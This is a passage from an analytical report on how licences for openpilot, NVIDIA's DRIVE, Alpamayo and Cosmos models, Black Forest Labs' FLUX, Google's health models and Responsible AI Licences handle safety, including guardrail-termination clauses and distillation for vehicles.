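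The Missouri crash is more relevant to driver monitoring. If the driver was asleep, investigators need to know whether monitoring was running, what warnings it gave and what the system did when nobody responded. 汽车商业评论 points out that the possible responses depend on the car. openpilot may be able to slow the car down if it controls the speed, but if it only steers, its only options may be to sound a warning or to give up the steering at high speed, which is itself dangerous.

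Dividing three deaths by 400 million miles gives a rate that is of little use for comparison with ordinary driving. The mileage includes driving with openpilot switched off, the five crashes are only those NHTSA has heard about, and people use such systems mostly on motorways, where fatal crashes are rarer per mile.

A preliminary evaluation can end with no action or lead to a deeper engineering analysis and then a recall. The ten newest investigations in NHTSA's public records, opened between 23 October and 19 November 2026, do not include an upgrade of the comma.ai investigation. comma.ai did not respond to requests for comment when the investigation became public. NHTSA is again collecting evidence about comma.ai's safety measures, this time from crashes, a decade after Hotz declined to sell a device on the agency's terms.

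### What a server ban costs

comma.ai's servers store recordings of an owner's drives and let the owner look through them. A subscription called comma prime adds mobile data, cloud storage and a longer warranty. A developer who needs recordings to find faults would miss these services, and so would an owner who has paid for the subscription. However, the driving assistance runs on the device in the car and needs no subscription. For an owner who wants only the steering and cruise control, a ban costs almost nothing.

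An owner who installs a fork of openpilot with weakened driver monitoring might never be banned if the device stays off comma.ai's servers. Apilot's makers describe the ban as a consequence of connecting and uploading, and according to openpilot's README, users can turn data collection off. The MIT licence permits the fork, and the trademark is irrelevant because the owner isn't selling anything under the openpilot name. The terms of service may give comma.ai a complaint about unsafe use, but it would first have to learn of that use. Road traffic law still applies, as it would if comma.ai had no rules.

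The ban works better on fork developers. Because comma.ai punishes users as well as developers, a developer who wants a large following has a reason to comply, and one compliant fork can apply the rules to thousands of drivers who have never read them. This may be partly why sunnypilot's makers enforce the rules. The list of unsafe forks also gives careful owners useful information, as Apilot's own warning shows. Neither effect changes the behaviour of an owner who deliberately chose a fork because it gives fewer alerts.

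Bans also have drawbacks for comma.ai, and arguably for safety. Hotz gave the software away to collect driving data, and each banned device stops supplying it. The company also can no longer monitor the cars whose software concerns it most. After a crash, investigators need to know which version was running and whether the software or the driver was in control. If the device has sent nothing to the servers, they have only what they can recover from the wreck.

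comma.ai has a stronger option, because it builds the hardware. It could make its devices refuse any fork that it had not checked. 汽车商业评论 considers tighter control of this kind better for safety and compliance, but expects it to reduce the freedom of users and developers to modify the software. Outside developers have used that freedom to help adapt openpilot to more than 300 car models. A determined owner could still run a fork on other equipment, since the README explains that a computer with a webcam and the right connectors can control a car too.

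## NVIDIA's driving models, from non-commercial to open commercial terms

NVIDIA, the American chip company, sells computers that many carmakers build into their vehicles. It also publishes software, driving data and AI models to help carmakers develop systems for those computers. When NVIDIA first released Alpamayo, a family of driving models, it allowed research but reserved commercial use. In August 2026 it put the whole family under a permissive licence. If NVIDIA had restricted commercial use for safety reasons, one would expect it to explain what had made the models safe enough to lift the restriction.

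### The DRIVE development licence

DRIVE is NVIDIA's brand of automotive hardware and software. NVIDIA licenses the software to developers under the Automotive Software License Agreement for Development, which covers testing and developing systems that run on NVIDIA chips. Companies, universities and individuals can accept the agreement, but makers of competing chips may not. Some of the software is free of charge, including the development version of the DRIVE OS operating system.

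NVIDIA allows "test vehicles which must be operated by you", for evaluation and test drives only, whereas Waymo forbids test drives altogether. "You" means the licensee, so a carmaker cannot lend the cars to customers as a trial. The clause does not require a person at the wheel, so a company could fairly claim to be operating a prototype that drives itself.

Production products and services need a separate agreement with NVIDIA. The public terms do not define "production" or set a test that a licensee must pass to get the agreement.

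Under the same clause on test vehicles, the licensee acknowledges that NVIDIA did not design or test the software for any system whose failure could injure or kill, unless NVIDIA has explicitly warranted that it complies with automotive safety standards. NVIDIA's examples of such systems include "autonomous vehicle applications" and "AI solutions for automotive products", which are presumably what most licensees want the software for. The warning does not forbid these uses, but it makes the licensee "solely responsible" for building in enough safety and redundancy and for complying with the law.

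Unlike Waymo's agreement, this imposes a real safety duty, but the licensee does not have to show anyone that the redundancy works. The only evidence of safety the licence mentions is the warranty, which would come from NVIDIA.

Two other clauses fit badly with road testing. One prohibits using NVIDIA's AI products to provide products or services "that present a risk of death or bodily harm to individuals". Every car presents such a risk, so the clause, read literally, would cancel the permission for test vehicles. NVIDIA's lawyers probably wrote it with other products in mind.

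The other clause makes benchmark results and performance data about the software confidential. A university could measure how often the software failed in its test car, but it would need NVIDIA's consent to publish the figures, even though publishing them could help keep other people safe.

### Terms for research models and driving data

NVIDIA has a stricter licence for some of its models, the Internal Scientific Research and Development Model License of 7 April 2025. It permits only internal research and development "in a non-production environment". Companies may use the models to develop new technologies, but nobody may distribute or deploy a model or anything derived from it. A university lab therefore could not send its fine-tuned version to another university to have the results checked.

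This licence does not mention vehicles or safety tests. It also does not define "deployed", so it is unclear whether a test drive counts as deployment. A cautious lab would keep the model on its own computers.

NVIDIA's terms for driving data are nearly the reverse of Waymo's. The Physical AI Autonomous Vehicles dataset contains 306,152 clips, about 1,700 hours of driving in 25 countries. NVIDIA licenses it only for the internal development of autonomous vehicles and driver-assistance systems "using NVIDIA technology", and confirms on the page for one part of the dataset that this use can be commercial. A robotaxi company can therefore use the clips, but a charity can't use them to study dangerous junctions, because that isn't vehicle development. The licence also forbids using the data to help public authorities enforce traffic laws.

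The phrase "using NVIDIA technology" is undefined, but it shows what NVIDIA gets in return for giving away data. Unlike Waymo, NVIDIA supplies the companies that build driverless cars, so it benefits when more of these cars are built, provided they contain its chips.

Permission lasts 12 months from download, after which the licensee must destroy all copies of the data. The licence does not mention models trained on the data, and the duty to destroy covers only the dataset, so a carmaker could probably keep using a trained model after the 12 months. A company planning to use the model in cars for a decade would still want written confirmation. As in the DRIVE licence, benchmark results are confidential, which is odd for a dataset that NVIDIA recommends for research and uses in a public competition.

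### Alpamayo 1 and its non-commercial licence

NVIDIA published the weights of Alpamayo 1, then called Alpamayo-R1, on 3 December 2025. According to NVIDIA's model card (*Alpamayo 1*, 2025), the model takes in video from four cameras and a record of the car's recent motion, then plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds and writes a short explanation of the manoeuvre.

NVIDIA released the code for running the model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but released the weights under a non-commercial licence, with commercial terms "available upon request". The code was therefore of limited use to a company, because it can't run the model without the weights.

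It is unclear whether the non-commercial licence mentioned vehicles or safety. Neither the model card nor the accompanying README, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1*, describes a term about either. NVIDIA's non-commercial licence for a different model limits everyone except NVIDIA and its affiliates to "research or evaluation purposes only", and that limit does not refer to vehicles. If Alpamayo 1's licence had the same wording, a university could have evaluated the model in a moving car without asking NVIDIA for permission. The model card's link to the licence led to a missing page until a user fixed it (duckyblue, in *Update README.md*).

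In the README, NVIDIA warns that Alpamayo 1 is not a complete driving system, has no access to some critical sensors, lacks the "diverse and redundant safety mechanisms" that a vehicle needs, and has not had automotive-grade validation. These are good reasons to keep the model off the road, but when NVIDIA directly addresses production use, it answers "No" because the weights have a non-commercial licence. Buying a commercial licence would remove that obstacle, but the model would still be unvalidated.

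In its January 2026 launch text, as carried by ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, NVIDIA already promised that later models in the family would have "options for commercial usage". The promise was not conditional on a safety result.

### What OpenMDW-1.1 permits

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open source projects, created OpenMDW with the PyTorch Foundation in 2025. Many developers were publishing models under licences written for ordinary software, which may not clearly cover weights or data. The foundation released version 1.1 on 28 May 2026.

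The licence is short enough that *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026) reproduces it in an email. Anyone may "deal in the Model Materials without restriction" under any applicable copyright, patent, database or trade secret rights. Anyone who passes the materials on must include the licence and the notices of origin. A user who sues somebody for patent or copyright infringement over the model loses all rights under the licence, unless the other side sued first. The licence places no conditions on how people use the model's outputs.

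OpenMDW-1.1 reserves no uses, so users don't need to ask permission. It also has no safety condition, unlike the Open Model License that NVIDIA has used for other models, which makes permission depend on keeping guardrails. Its closest provision makes the user solely responsible for "performing any due diligence" or other investigation into the model. A company that skips the investigation bears the risk but keeps its licence.

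The publisher chooses which materials the licence covers, a point that Chestek (2026), in *For Approval*, asked the foundation to confirm. TechTarget describes this choice as the main difference from definitions of open AI that prescribe what a developer must share. NVIDIA has chosen to cover the Alpamayo weights but keeps private the roughly 115,000 hours of video used to train the newest model. It still offers its public driving data only under the 12-month licence. Outside engineers can run the model as often as they like but cannot look up whether its training video included, for example, a level crossing in snow.

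Dolan submitted the licence to the Open Source Initiative on 13 August 2026 and affirmed that it meets the Open Source Definition. The discussion was still continuing at the end of that month, when Duan (2026), in *For Approval*, raised a concern about databases connected to a model.

### Distillation, or how a cloud model reaches a car

NVIDIA released the weights of Alpamayo 2 Super on 4 August 2026 under OpenMDW-1.1. It announced at the same time that the licence would apply to the whole Alpamayo family, so that developers could deploy any of the models commercially "without requiring additional permissions".

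However, NVIDIA does not expect anyone to put Alpamayo 2 Super itself in a car. NVIDIA's fact sheet, *LLM Info* (2026), describes the published models as teacher models that run in the cloud. Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters and needed about 76 gigabytes of memory with seven cameras in NVIDIA's measurement, more than the 64 gigabytes in DRIVE AGX Thor, the car computer NVIDIA recommends.

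Developers usually get round this by distillation, in which they train a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. A company that wants to run driverless delivery vans, for example, would record video from its vans and feed the clips to the teacher, Alpamayo 2 Super, in a data centre. For each clip, the teacher produces a planned path and an explanation. The company then gives the student the same clips and adjusts the student's parameters until its paths are close to the teacher's.

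NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* calls this "output supervision". It also mentions "feature supervision", in which the student learns to match the teacher's internal representation of the scene as well as, or instead of, its answers. Finally, the company can store the student's parameters at lower numerical precision to save memory, and install the student in the vans.

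A non-commercial licence would not have allowed the company to run the teacher to build a product, even if the teacher never left the data centre, because that is itself a commercial use. Under OpenMDW-1.1 the company may run the teacher for profit, and a student trained only on the outputs carries no licence conditions. NVIDIA confirms that companies can deploy distilled models commercially without further permission. If the company starts from the teacher's weights and shrinks them, it should keep the notices when it distributes the result.

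Distillation also makes NVIDIA's test results weaker evidence, because NVIDIA has never tested the model that steers the van. The student can copy its teacher's mistakes and add its own. It has less capacity, and the rare situations for which NVIDIA built Alpamayo may be among the first things it fails to learn, since they make up so little of the training. A good score for the teacher suggests the student may do well too, but the company would have to test the student in its own vans to know.

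### What each licence required before road use

The table lists what the published terms required of a licensee before using the models on the road. The last column covers any proof the licensee had to give NVIDIA, not what the law might require.

| Terms | Test drives | Sale or public service | Proof of safety owed to NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIVE development licence | Allowed in vehicles the licensee operates | Separate agreement needed | None in the public terms |
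| Internal research licence, April 2025 | Not mentioned, but deployment is forbidden | Forbidden | None |
| Driving dataset licence | Not mentioned; internal vehicle development is allowed | Data may not be distributed; trained models are not mentioned | None |
| Alpamayo 1 weights, December 2025 | Not mentioned in the model card or README | Commercial licence on request | None in the model card or README |
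| Alpamayo family under OpenMDW-1.1, August 2026 | Allowed | Allowed | None |

Since the August change, commercial users of the Alpamayo weights no longer need to ask NVIDIA for permission. NVIDIA had no published safety test for commercial licence applicants, but it may have asked about their safety work and could have refused a careless applicant, an opportunity it has now given up for these weights.

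NVIDIA still controls other parts of the system. A van company that runs its student on DRIVE OS needs a production agreement for the operating system, and one that trains on NVIDIA's clips must accept the dataset licence. NVIDIA also licenses the ready-made package for running Alpamayo 1.5 under its own software terms, according to its *Alpamayo-1.5-10B Container Overview*, although the model inside is under OpenMDW-1.1. A company that uses its own data and another maker's chips could avoid all three sets of terms.

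### Whether the models had become safe enough

In its announcement, NVIDIA gives mainly commercial reasons for the change of licence: developers keep control of their data, can build on the model without retraining everything, and get a "direct path from adaptation to deployment". It also lists "safer, more transparent" deployment among the benefits of its open models, but this is a prediction about the effects of openness, and NVIDIA did not present the change as the result of a safety finding.

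The change also followed a wider shift in NVIDIA's licensing. When the Linux Foundation (2026) released OpenMDW-1.1 in May, NVIDIA said it would use the licence for four other model families, including its Isaac GR00T robot models. Alpamayo was not yet on the list. Kari Briski, an NVIDIA vice president, described the decision as a move to "a simpler, more consistent standard". NVIDIA also has an interest in giving its driving models away, since it recommends its own car computers for running the student models.

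Alpamayo 1 provides the best evidence that safety results did not cause the change. NVIDIA's August fact sheet lists the same two driving scores for it as the December model card, yet a company that needed NVIDIA's permission in December to sell a product based on the model no longer needed it in August.

For the newer models NVIDIA published several benchmark results, all from its own testing:

- On recorded drives, the best of six paths proposed by Alpamayo 2 Super was on average 0.911 metres from the path the car actually took over 6.4 seconds. The figure for Alpamayo 1.5, released in March, was 0.916 metres.
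- In AlpaSim, a simulator in which the model's actions change what happens next, Alpamayo 2 Super scored 1.50 and Alpamayo 1.5 scored 1.37. Higher is better, but the margins of error overlap.
- On LingoQA, a test of answering questions about driving scenes, Alpamayo 2 Super came first of 37 models.
- On NVIDIA's own test of reasoning about unusual driving situations, it scored 0.433, and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502.

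The first result offers limited reassurance, because a car has to follow one path without knowing which of the six will be closest. The improvement over Alpamayo 1.5 is also only half a centimetre. Simulation is more informative, because a model's drift out of its lane affects what happens next. Even so, in these documents NVIDIA sets no minimum score for road use and does not convert the scores into a crash rate.

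Alpamayo 1.5 probably improves on Alpamayo 1 by much less than the fact sheet suggests. The fact sheet lists AlpaSim scores of 0.73 for Alpamayo 1 and 1.37 for Alpamayo 1.5, but the later model's own card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), gives it 0.81 on 910 scenarios, the same number of scenarios used for Alpamayo 1. The test or the scoring has evidently changed. The card also contains an unfinished editing note beside some of its benchmark claims, ending "Reminder not to publish", though by then NVIDIA had labelled the model "ready for commercial use".

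The fact sheet refers to successful road tests in a city, reported in the Alpamayo-R1 paper, with a computing delay of 99 milliseconds. It does not give the mileage or the number of times a driver had to intervene, so an outsider cannot tell how much the tests covered.

NVIDIA argues that the written explanations improve safety because engineers can check them. If a model records that it slowed for a cyclist, engineers can check whether there was a cyclist, and can tell whether an error came from misreading the scene or from choosing the wrong response to it. NVIDIA says the explanations feed into Halos, its safety system for vehicles, and support work towards ISO/PAS 8800, a standard for AI safety in road vehicles.

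This should help engineers if the explanation matches what the car does. According to the fact sheet, a further stage of training in the Alpamayo-R1 paper improved that match by 37 per cent, so it was far from perfect before. According to the README for Alpamayo 1, the published weights did not go through that stage. These weights are now also available for commercial use.

### Who carries the duty now

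The company that builds the vehicle system has to make it safe, whichever licence applies. The DRIVE licence made this duty a term of the contract. OpenMDW-1.1 has no such term, and it excludes the provider's liability for any damage arising from the model's use.

NVIDIA's advice about testing has stayed the same throughout. NVIDIA's model card *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) states that putting the model into a larger system "requires additional testing", both of single parts and of the whole, before deployment. The cards for Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 contain the same paragraph. The advice is sensible, but OpenMDW-1.1 does not make permission depend on following it. A developer who ignores it might have to answer to a regulator or an injured person, but would not breach the licence.

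NVIDIA separately offers some of the protection that the README listed as missing from Alpamayo 1. Its Alpamayo Stack combines an in-vehicle driving model with "independent safety safeguards" and Halos, on NVIDIA's Hyperion vehicle platform. A company that downloads only the weights has to build its own safeguards, but the licence does not make this a condition of use.

It is too early to tell how companies will use this freedom. NVIDIA counted more than 600,000 downloads of the models by August 2026, but its director of autonomous vehicle research, Marco Pavone, cautions against treating them as confirmed use in production vehicles. NVIDIA expected the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

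## Licences that end when a safety control is removed

From January 2025, NVIDIA let companies use some of its models commercially without asking, but they lost the licence if they disabled a safety guardrail. When it later opened its Alpamayo driving models to commercial use, it attached no safety condition. comma.ai cannot end the licence for modified versions of openpilot if someone disables a safety control. Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, and Google, in its terms for medical models, also tie permission to safety, in different ways.

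### NVIDIA's guardrail clause, version by version

The NVIDIA Open Model License began without a guardrail clause. The version of 14 June 2024 allowed commercial use, modification and distribution. A user's rights ended automatically only if that user sued, claiming that the model infringed a copyright or patent. NVIDIA encouraged users to take reasonable measures against bias and harm, but prohibited only illegal uses.

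The clause appeared with Cosmos, a family of models that generate video of physical scenes for training robots and driverless cars. The January 2025 licence text published with NVIDIA's *Cosmos Guardrail1* already contains it. NVIDIA's catalogue page *Cosmos-1.0-Guardrail* describes the separate programs that made up the supplied guardrail. They include a list of blocked keywords, a classifier that sorts frames of generated video into safe and unsafe, and a filter that pixelates faces larger than 20 by 20 pixels.

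The clause covered much more than these filters. In the version of 28 April 2025, NVIDIA automatically ended the rights of anyone who bypassed or disabled a safety guardrail or made one less effective. The same applied to the guardrail's settings, to encryption and log-in controls, and to any other "technical limitation" in the model. The clause made no exception for research, for accidents or for replacing a guardrail with a better one. In a second licence that month, the Models Community License, NVIDIA (2025) prohibited the same acts and extended the ban to guardrails in modified models.

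The part of the clause about efficacy is the hardest to apply. In a system card for Cosmos, NVIDIA says it expects developers to fine-tune the models on their own data. If a fine-tuned model then produces more scenes that the filter fails to recognise, the developer has arguably made the filter less effective without changing it, and the clause does not require intent.

NVIDIA had softened the clause by 23 September 2025, in a copy of the licence attached to a model on Hugging Face. The 24 October version let users keep their rights if they had "a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". It still allowed developers to put their own terms on modified models, so the condition may not bind someone who receives a modified version.

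NVIDIA (2025) then left the guardrail clause out of the licence it published on 15 December for Nemotron, its family of language models. It also made the licence irrevocable and dropped a requirement to follow its separate "Trustworthy AI" terms. The licence now ends automatically only if the user sues for infringement. NVIDIA (2026) used almost the same text for its Open Model Agreement, released on 2 April, which also has no guardrail clause.

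| NVIDIA text | User disables a guardrail | User replaces it with a similar one |
|---|---|---|
| Open Model License, June 2024 | Keeps the licence | Keeps the licence |
| Open Model License, January and April 2025 | Loses all rights | Loses all rights |
| Open Model License, September and October 2025 | Loses all rights | Keeps the licence if the replacement also suits the use |
| Nemotron licence, December 2025 | Keeps the licence | Keeps the licence |
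| Open Model Agreement, April 2026 | Keeps the licence | Keeps the licence |

The guardrail condition may still apply to some models. In its August 2026 list of licences, NVIDIA puts Nemotron 3 and Cosmos 3 under OpenMDW-1.1, the permissive licence it also chose for Alpamayo. But it lists its Isaac GR00T robot models and its biology and weather models under the Open Model License, without giving a version. If it means the October 2025 text, the condition still covers models that control humanoid robots. It probably won't cover future GR00T releases, since NVIDIA plans to use OpenMDW-1.1 for them.

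### NVIDIA's reasons and users' objections

NVIDIA gives no reason for dropping the clause in either of the licences that omit it. Its later statements about OpenMDW are about convenience. In *What is OpenMDW and how does it help physical AI teams* (2026), NVIDIA recommends the licence because it "removes administrative friction" for teams building robots and vehicles. The Linux Foundation complains of custom AI licences with "restrictive usage limitations", but its announcement of OpenMDW-1.1 does not mention guardrails. NVIDIA does not claim in any of these texts that the guardrails had become unnecessary.

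In *Nvidia updated the Nemotron Super 3 122B A12B license*, a post on a Reddit forum for people who run language models on their own computers, __JockY__ welcomed the end of the old terms' "rug-pull clauses". A rug pull here is the withdrawal of a model after people have built on it. Users could lose the model under the guardrail clause, or if NVIDIA updated the agreement to comply with the law and they did not accept the new terms.

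The post includes an AI-generated comparison of the two licences, which describes the guardrail change as the most significant one for operators but quotes the clause without its exception for similar guardrails. A developer who relied on a summary like this would have thought the October licence was as strict as the April one. A single post cannot show how many developers shared the objection, but it suggests that the condition worried some people who had no evident plan to misuse a model.

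### A company replaces the supplied filter

A company that makes delivery robots might use a Cosmos model to generate street video for training the robots to recognise whether a pedestrian has seen them. The supplied filter pixelates faces, so the video would not show where anyone is looking.

The company therefore replaces the supplied guardrail with its own. The replacement's face filter leaves invented faces visible but deletes any clip in which a face matches a real person in the company's source footage. The company also installs a classifier for unsafe scenes, trained on street video.

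Under the April 2025 text, the company would lose its licence on the day it swapped the filters, however good the new ones were. It would have been safest to email NVIDIA first and ask for a custom licence, which NVIDIA offered for Cosmos. Under the October text, the company keeps its licence if its guardrail is "substantially similar" to NVIDIA's and appropriate for its use.

Suppose the company tests both classifiers on 1,000 unsafe clips, of which 900 show serious injuries and 100 show nudity:

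| Classifier | Injury clips caught (of 900) | Nudity clips caught (of 100) | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's | 810 | 90 | 100 |
| The company's | 882 | 60 | 58 |

The company's classifier misses far fewer clips overall but four times as many with nudity. That may be sensible for someone generating street scenes, and the phrase "appropriate for your use case" seems to allow it. But if "substantially similar" means similar for each kind of harm, the replacement doesn't meet the requirement.

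The face filter is harder to judge because it works on a different principle. The company's method may protect the privacy of real people about as well as NVIDIA's blurring, but it does much less to prevent realistic video of people who could be mistaken for someone real. How well it replaces the blurring therefore depends on whether NVIDIA also wanted to prevent such video.

NVIDIA's agreement does not set a test or pass mark for whether a filter is similar enough, or name anyone to decide. The company using the model decides first, and has an interest in finding that its filter qualifies. NVIDIA can disagree if it learns of the change. A dispute would go to a state or federal court in Santa Clara County, California, which would have to compare the filters without a standard from the contract. The agreement does not require the company to run the comparison in the table or keep the results.

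NVIDIA would probably never find out that the company had changed the filter. The filter runs on the company's own computers, and the agreement neither requires the company to report a change nor gives NVIDIA a right of inspection. NVIDIA might still learn of the change from an employee, published code, or a leak of offensive video.

Automatic termination matters most if the swap is discovered later. NVIDIA does not have to give notice or allow the company time to restore the old filter. If a court found two years afterwards that the replacement was not similar enough, the licence would have ended on the day of the swap. The company would have been using the model without permission since then, even though the model kept working.

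The company might also lose its rights to other NVIDIA models it got on the same terms, because the guardrail clause ends "your rights under this Agreement", whereas a lawsuit by a user ends the licence only for the model concerned. NVIDIA claims no ownership of outputs and does not count them as derivative models, so the company could probably keep the video it made before the swap and anything it trained on that video, including its robots.

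### The duty to filter or review FLUX images

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* lets people use the company's FLUX image models free of charge for non-commercial purposes if they either filter or review the output. Filters must prevent the creation or spread of unlawful or infringing content, but users may choose the supplied filters or different ones. Users who choose review must make sure images are reviewed before anyone distributes or displays them. Either way, users must disclose that an image is AI-generated where the law requires it.

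This is close to a supervision test. An operator who wants the model to publish images unattended needs a filter, whereas one who has a person check every image does not. (The licence says only "review", but the model card, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev*, calls it "manual review".)

The delivery-robot company would have a stronger case here, at least about its right to choose a filter. The standard is still vague, because Black Forest Labs does not set an acceptable error rate. No filter catches everything, so if "prevent" means prevent in every case, a single miss is a breach, and any breach ends the licence automatically. Another clause forbids users to circumvent "any security or protection" that Black Forest Labs uses with the model. The express freedom to choose filters probably prevails over this clause, but a user who replaced the supplied filter would have to argue that it does.

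Black Forest Labs' *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2025) also require paying business customers to filter or review. The company can insist on filters that it provides or endorses, so it has the final say over which filters customers use. Customers must also report usage data, such as the number of images they generate, and delete the models when the licence ends. Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms*, revised in August 2026, contain the same duty to filter or review.

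Black Forest Labs has some evidence that filters are worth requiring. Its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) explains that people can deploy open weights without the developer's oversight, and that a developer who discovers a flaw after release cannot withdraw every copy. Before releasing its five FLUX.2 models, the company hired the firm Cinder to test them and several rival models with nearly 4,000 prompts for sexual images of children or intimate images of people who had not consented.

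The FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models. Further tests suggested that standard moderation could remove nearly all the remaining vulnerabilities. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that the tests could not directly measure what happens when someone deliberately modifies a model, which is when a user is least likely to respect the licence.

The company does not require filters for all its open models. It released the two smallest FLUX.2 models under Apache 2.0, which has no such condition. They belong to a compact series called klein that showed the fewest vulnerabilities, so the choice of licence may have reflected a judgement about risk. But the larger klein models come under the non-commercial licence, which does require filters, so commercial value may explain the difference better than safety does.

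Black Forest Labs says in its model card that it "may approach known deployers" of FLUX.2 [dev] at random to verify that they have filters or manual review. This is more than NVIDIA proposed, but the model's non-commercial licence does not oblige deployers to answer. Hugging Face counted 320,657 downloads of the model in one month. Many of those must be repeat downloads, but Black Forest Labs can still know only a fraction of the users. The check would also show only that a filter exists, not how well it works.

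The company released FLUX 3 Image Klein in October 2026 under different terms, the "FLUX Kommunity License", which allows free commercial use to anyone with annual revenue under $5 million, according to Releasebot's *Black Forest Labs Release Notes* (2026). The announcement describes safeguards in training and testing but does not mention a requirement to use a filter, though the licence may contain one. A month earlier, the company had published FLUX 3 Action, an open-weight model that controls robots. A filter for unlawful images would not stop a robot arm from hitting someone, so a safety condition for that model would have to require a different control, such as a limit on force.

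### Google's reliance on health regulators

Google's terms for its open health models leave health regulators to judge safety. The terms do not exempt research from the duty to seek authorisation. Google defines clinical use as any use in diagnosing or treating patients, "including as part of a research study", and its definition of authorisation includes approvals to conduct research. A university that tries a model on patients may therefore need the same kind of approval as a company.

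Google's terms are weaker than these definitions suggest. They don't directly forbid clinical use without authorisation, and they require developers to seek authorisation only as a condition of copying or distributing the models. A separate clause makes up for most of this by forbidding any unlawful use. Where the law requires approval before treatment, a developer who uses a model on patients while an application is pending breaches that clause.

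Google warns that its MedGemma model "isn't yet clinical-grade" but lets developers use it for any purpose its terms allow. A firm could, for example, adapt it to look for pneumonia on chest X-rays. If the firm needs authorisation, the regulator can ask how often the adapted version misses pneumonia, which is more useful to a patient than Google's results for the original model. Neither NVIDIA's clause nor Black Forest Labs' filter requirement makes developers show an independent reviewer evidence about the finished product before anyone uses it.

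The arrangement works only where a regulator has authority over the product. The firm must first decide whether its software needs approval in each country where the software is sold, and Google does not promise to check that decision. (Makers of medical tests have long used research-only labels at a similar boundary, which a later section covers.) The delivery-robot company also has no equivalent regulator to send its video filter to.

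Google's terms protect Google as well as patients. They forbid any use that could lead a regulator to treat Google as the "manufacturer" of a medical device, and Google may end the licence if it reasonably concludes that a regulator might do so. Even after a breach, the licence ends only if Google decides to end it, and the developer must then delete every copy, including modified models. An honest developer will therefore know when the licence has ended, which was less certain under NVIDIA's clause.

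Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which forms part of the terms, is hard to reconcile with this. It bans attempts to circumvent safety filters, with no exception for replacing a filter with a similar one. It also bans "automated decisions" in fields that affect people's rights or well-being, including healthcare. Read literally, this would stop the firm from selling a tool that acts on its own diagnosis, even if a regulator had approved it. Google may have meant something narrower, since it lists the ban under content intended to mislead.

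### Whether the condition follows the risk

The best argument for guardrail conditions is that they apply to what makes a model dangerous. A hobbyist who runs an image model without a filter can harm the person in a fake picture as badly as a large company can. A revenue threshold would exempt the hobbyist, whereas the FLUX terms require both to filter or review. A business can also use a model such as Cosmos commercially without negotiating if it keeps the guardrail, which costs little if the licensor supplies the filter.

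The condition also gives the licensor grounds to act before it can prove harm. Black Forest Labs says it sends takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse its models. If the company can see how a service works, it should be able to prove that a filter is missing more easily than it can prove why someone generated an image.

However, people who intend to misuse a model have little reason to obey the condition, and even those who want to comply may not know how. NVIDIA's licence list, for example, puts Cosmos 3 under OpenMDW-1.1, which has no guardrail condition, but the Cosmos 3 system card still refers to the Open Model License and includes a warning about the strict termination rule from early 2025. A cautious company would keep the supplied filter or pay a lawyer to find out which document applies, while a careless one would probably never notice the conflict.

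Strict clauses can also obstruct safety research. Under NVIDIA's April 2025 text, a university that removed a model's guardrail to measure how the model behaved without it would have lost its licence, while a company could sell a product based on the same model as long as the guardrail stayed on. The October exception would not have helped much, because installing a similar guardrail would defeat the experiment. The FLUX licence is less restrictive. It lets a laboratory generate images without a filter if it reviews them before sharing them, but it still prohibits generating unlawful content.

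A guardrail clause protects only the controls the licensor has built, which is its main weakness for machines that act on their own. NVIDIA's term "technical limitation" could cover a speed limit in a robot model, in which case a user who removed the limit would lose the licence. But if the model came without a speed limit, the user could run the robot at any speed and still comply with the licence.

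NVIDIA could have made its October exception much clearer by publishing a set of test clips and a minimum score for replacement filters. The delivery-robot company would then have known whether its filter qualified, and would have had to produce evidence about the filter before relying on the exception. The test would need regular updating, and developers might tune their filters to pass it, but it would still give a court more guidance than the words "substantially similar".

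## Responsible AI Licences and limits on automated decisions

Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, rely on lists of forbidden purposes rather than on guardrails. The RAIL Initiative, which volunteers set up in 2019, promotes these licences. Critical Science Reading Group's *Responsible AI licenses (RAIL)* (2025) defines a RAIL as a licence that contains such a list and a term passing the restrictions on to later users. The best-known list bans some fully automated decisions, which is the closest these licences come to limiting autonomous deployment.

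### Thirteen forbidden uses

In May 2022 the research collaboration BigScience wrote a RAIL for its multilingual language model BLOOM (BigScience, 2022). Three months later it adapted the text into the Open RAIL-M licence, which any developer could apply to a machine-learning model (BigScience, 2022). The licence forbids 13 uses. Some depend on intent, such as spreading false information in order to harm others. Others are forbidden whatever the motive, including interpreting medical results, predicting for the police whether someone will commit a crime, and running a bot that posts text without disclosing that a machine wrote it.

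The bans apply equally to universities and companies, and the licence has no procedure for lifting them. A hospital that used a diagnostic tool would breach the medical ban even if a regulator had approved the tool, whereas Google's terms for its health models let the regulator decide whether such use is allowed.

The list of restricted uses can also affect researchers. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a Hugging Face page that yjernite opened for comments, a user objected that the disclosure rule affected the whole field of linguistic steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text. A disclaimer that a machine wrote the text would make the hiding less effective. The May version covered generating undisclosed text "in any context". The August version covers people who generate or spread text and also place it in a context without the disclaimer, so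 an experiment that stays in the laboratory is probably allowed.

The pass-through term requires anyone who shares the model to write the restrictions into an enforceable agreement with the recipient. Offering the model as an online service counts as sharing, and the service's users must accept the restrictions too. The term also covers any model trained on the original's outputs to perform similarly. If Alpamayo were licensed under Open RAIL-M instead of OpenMDW-1.1, all 13 restrictions would apply to a model distilled from it for use in a vehicle.

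The remedies are weaker than the list suggests. BigScience reserves the right to restrict forbidden use remotely, but a licensor has no obvious way to do that with a copy on somebody else's computer. The copyright permission is "irrevocable", and the licence has no equivalent of NVIDIA's guardrail clause, which ended permission after a breach. A licensor would have to argue that the copyright permission never covered the forbidden use.

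### Research-only and open versions

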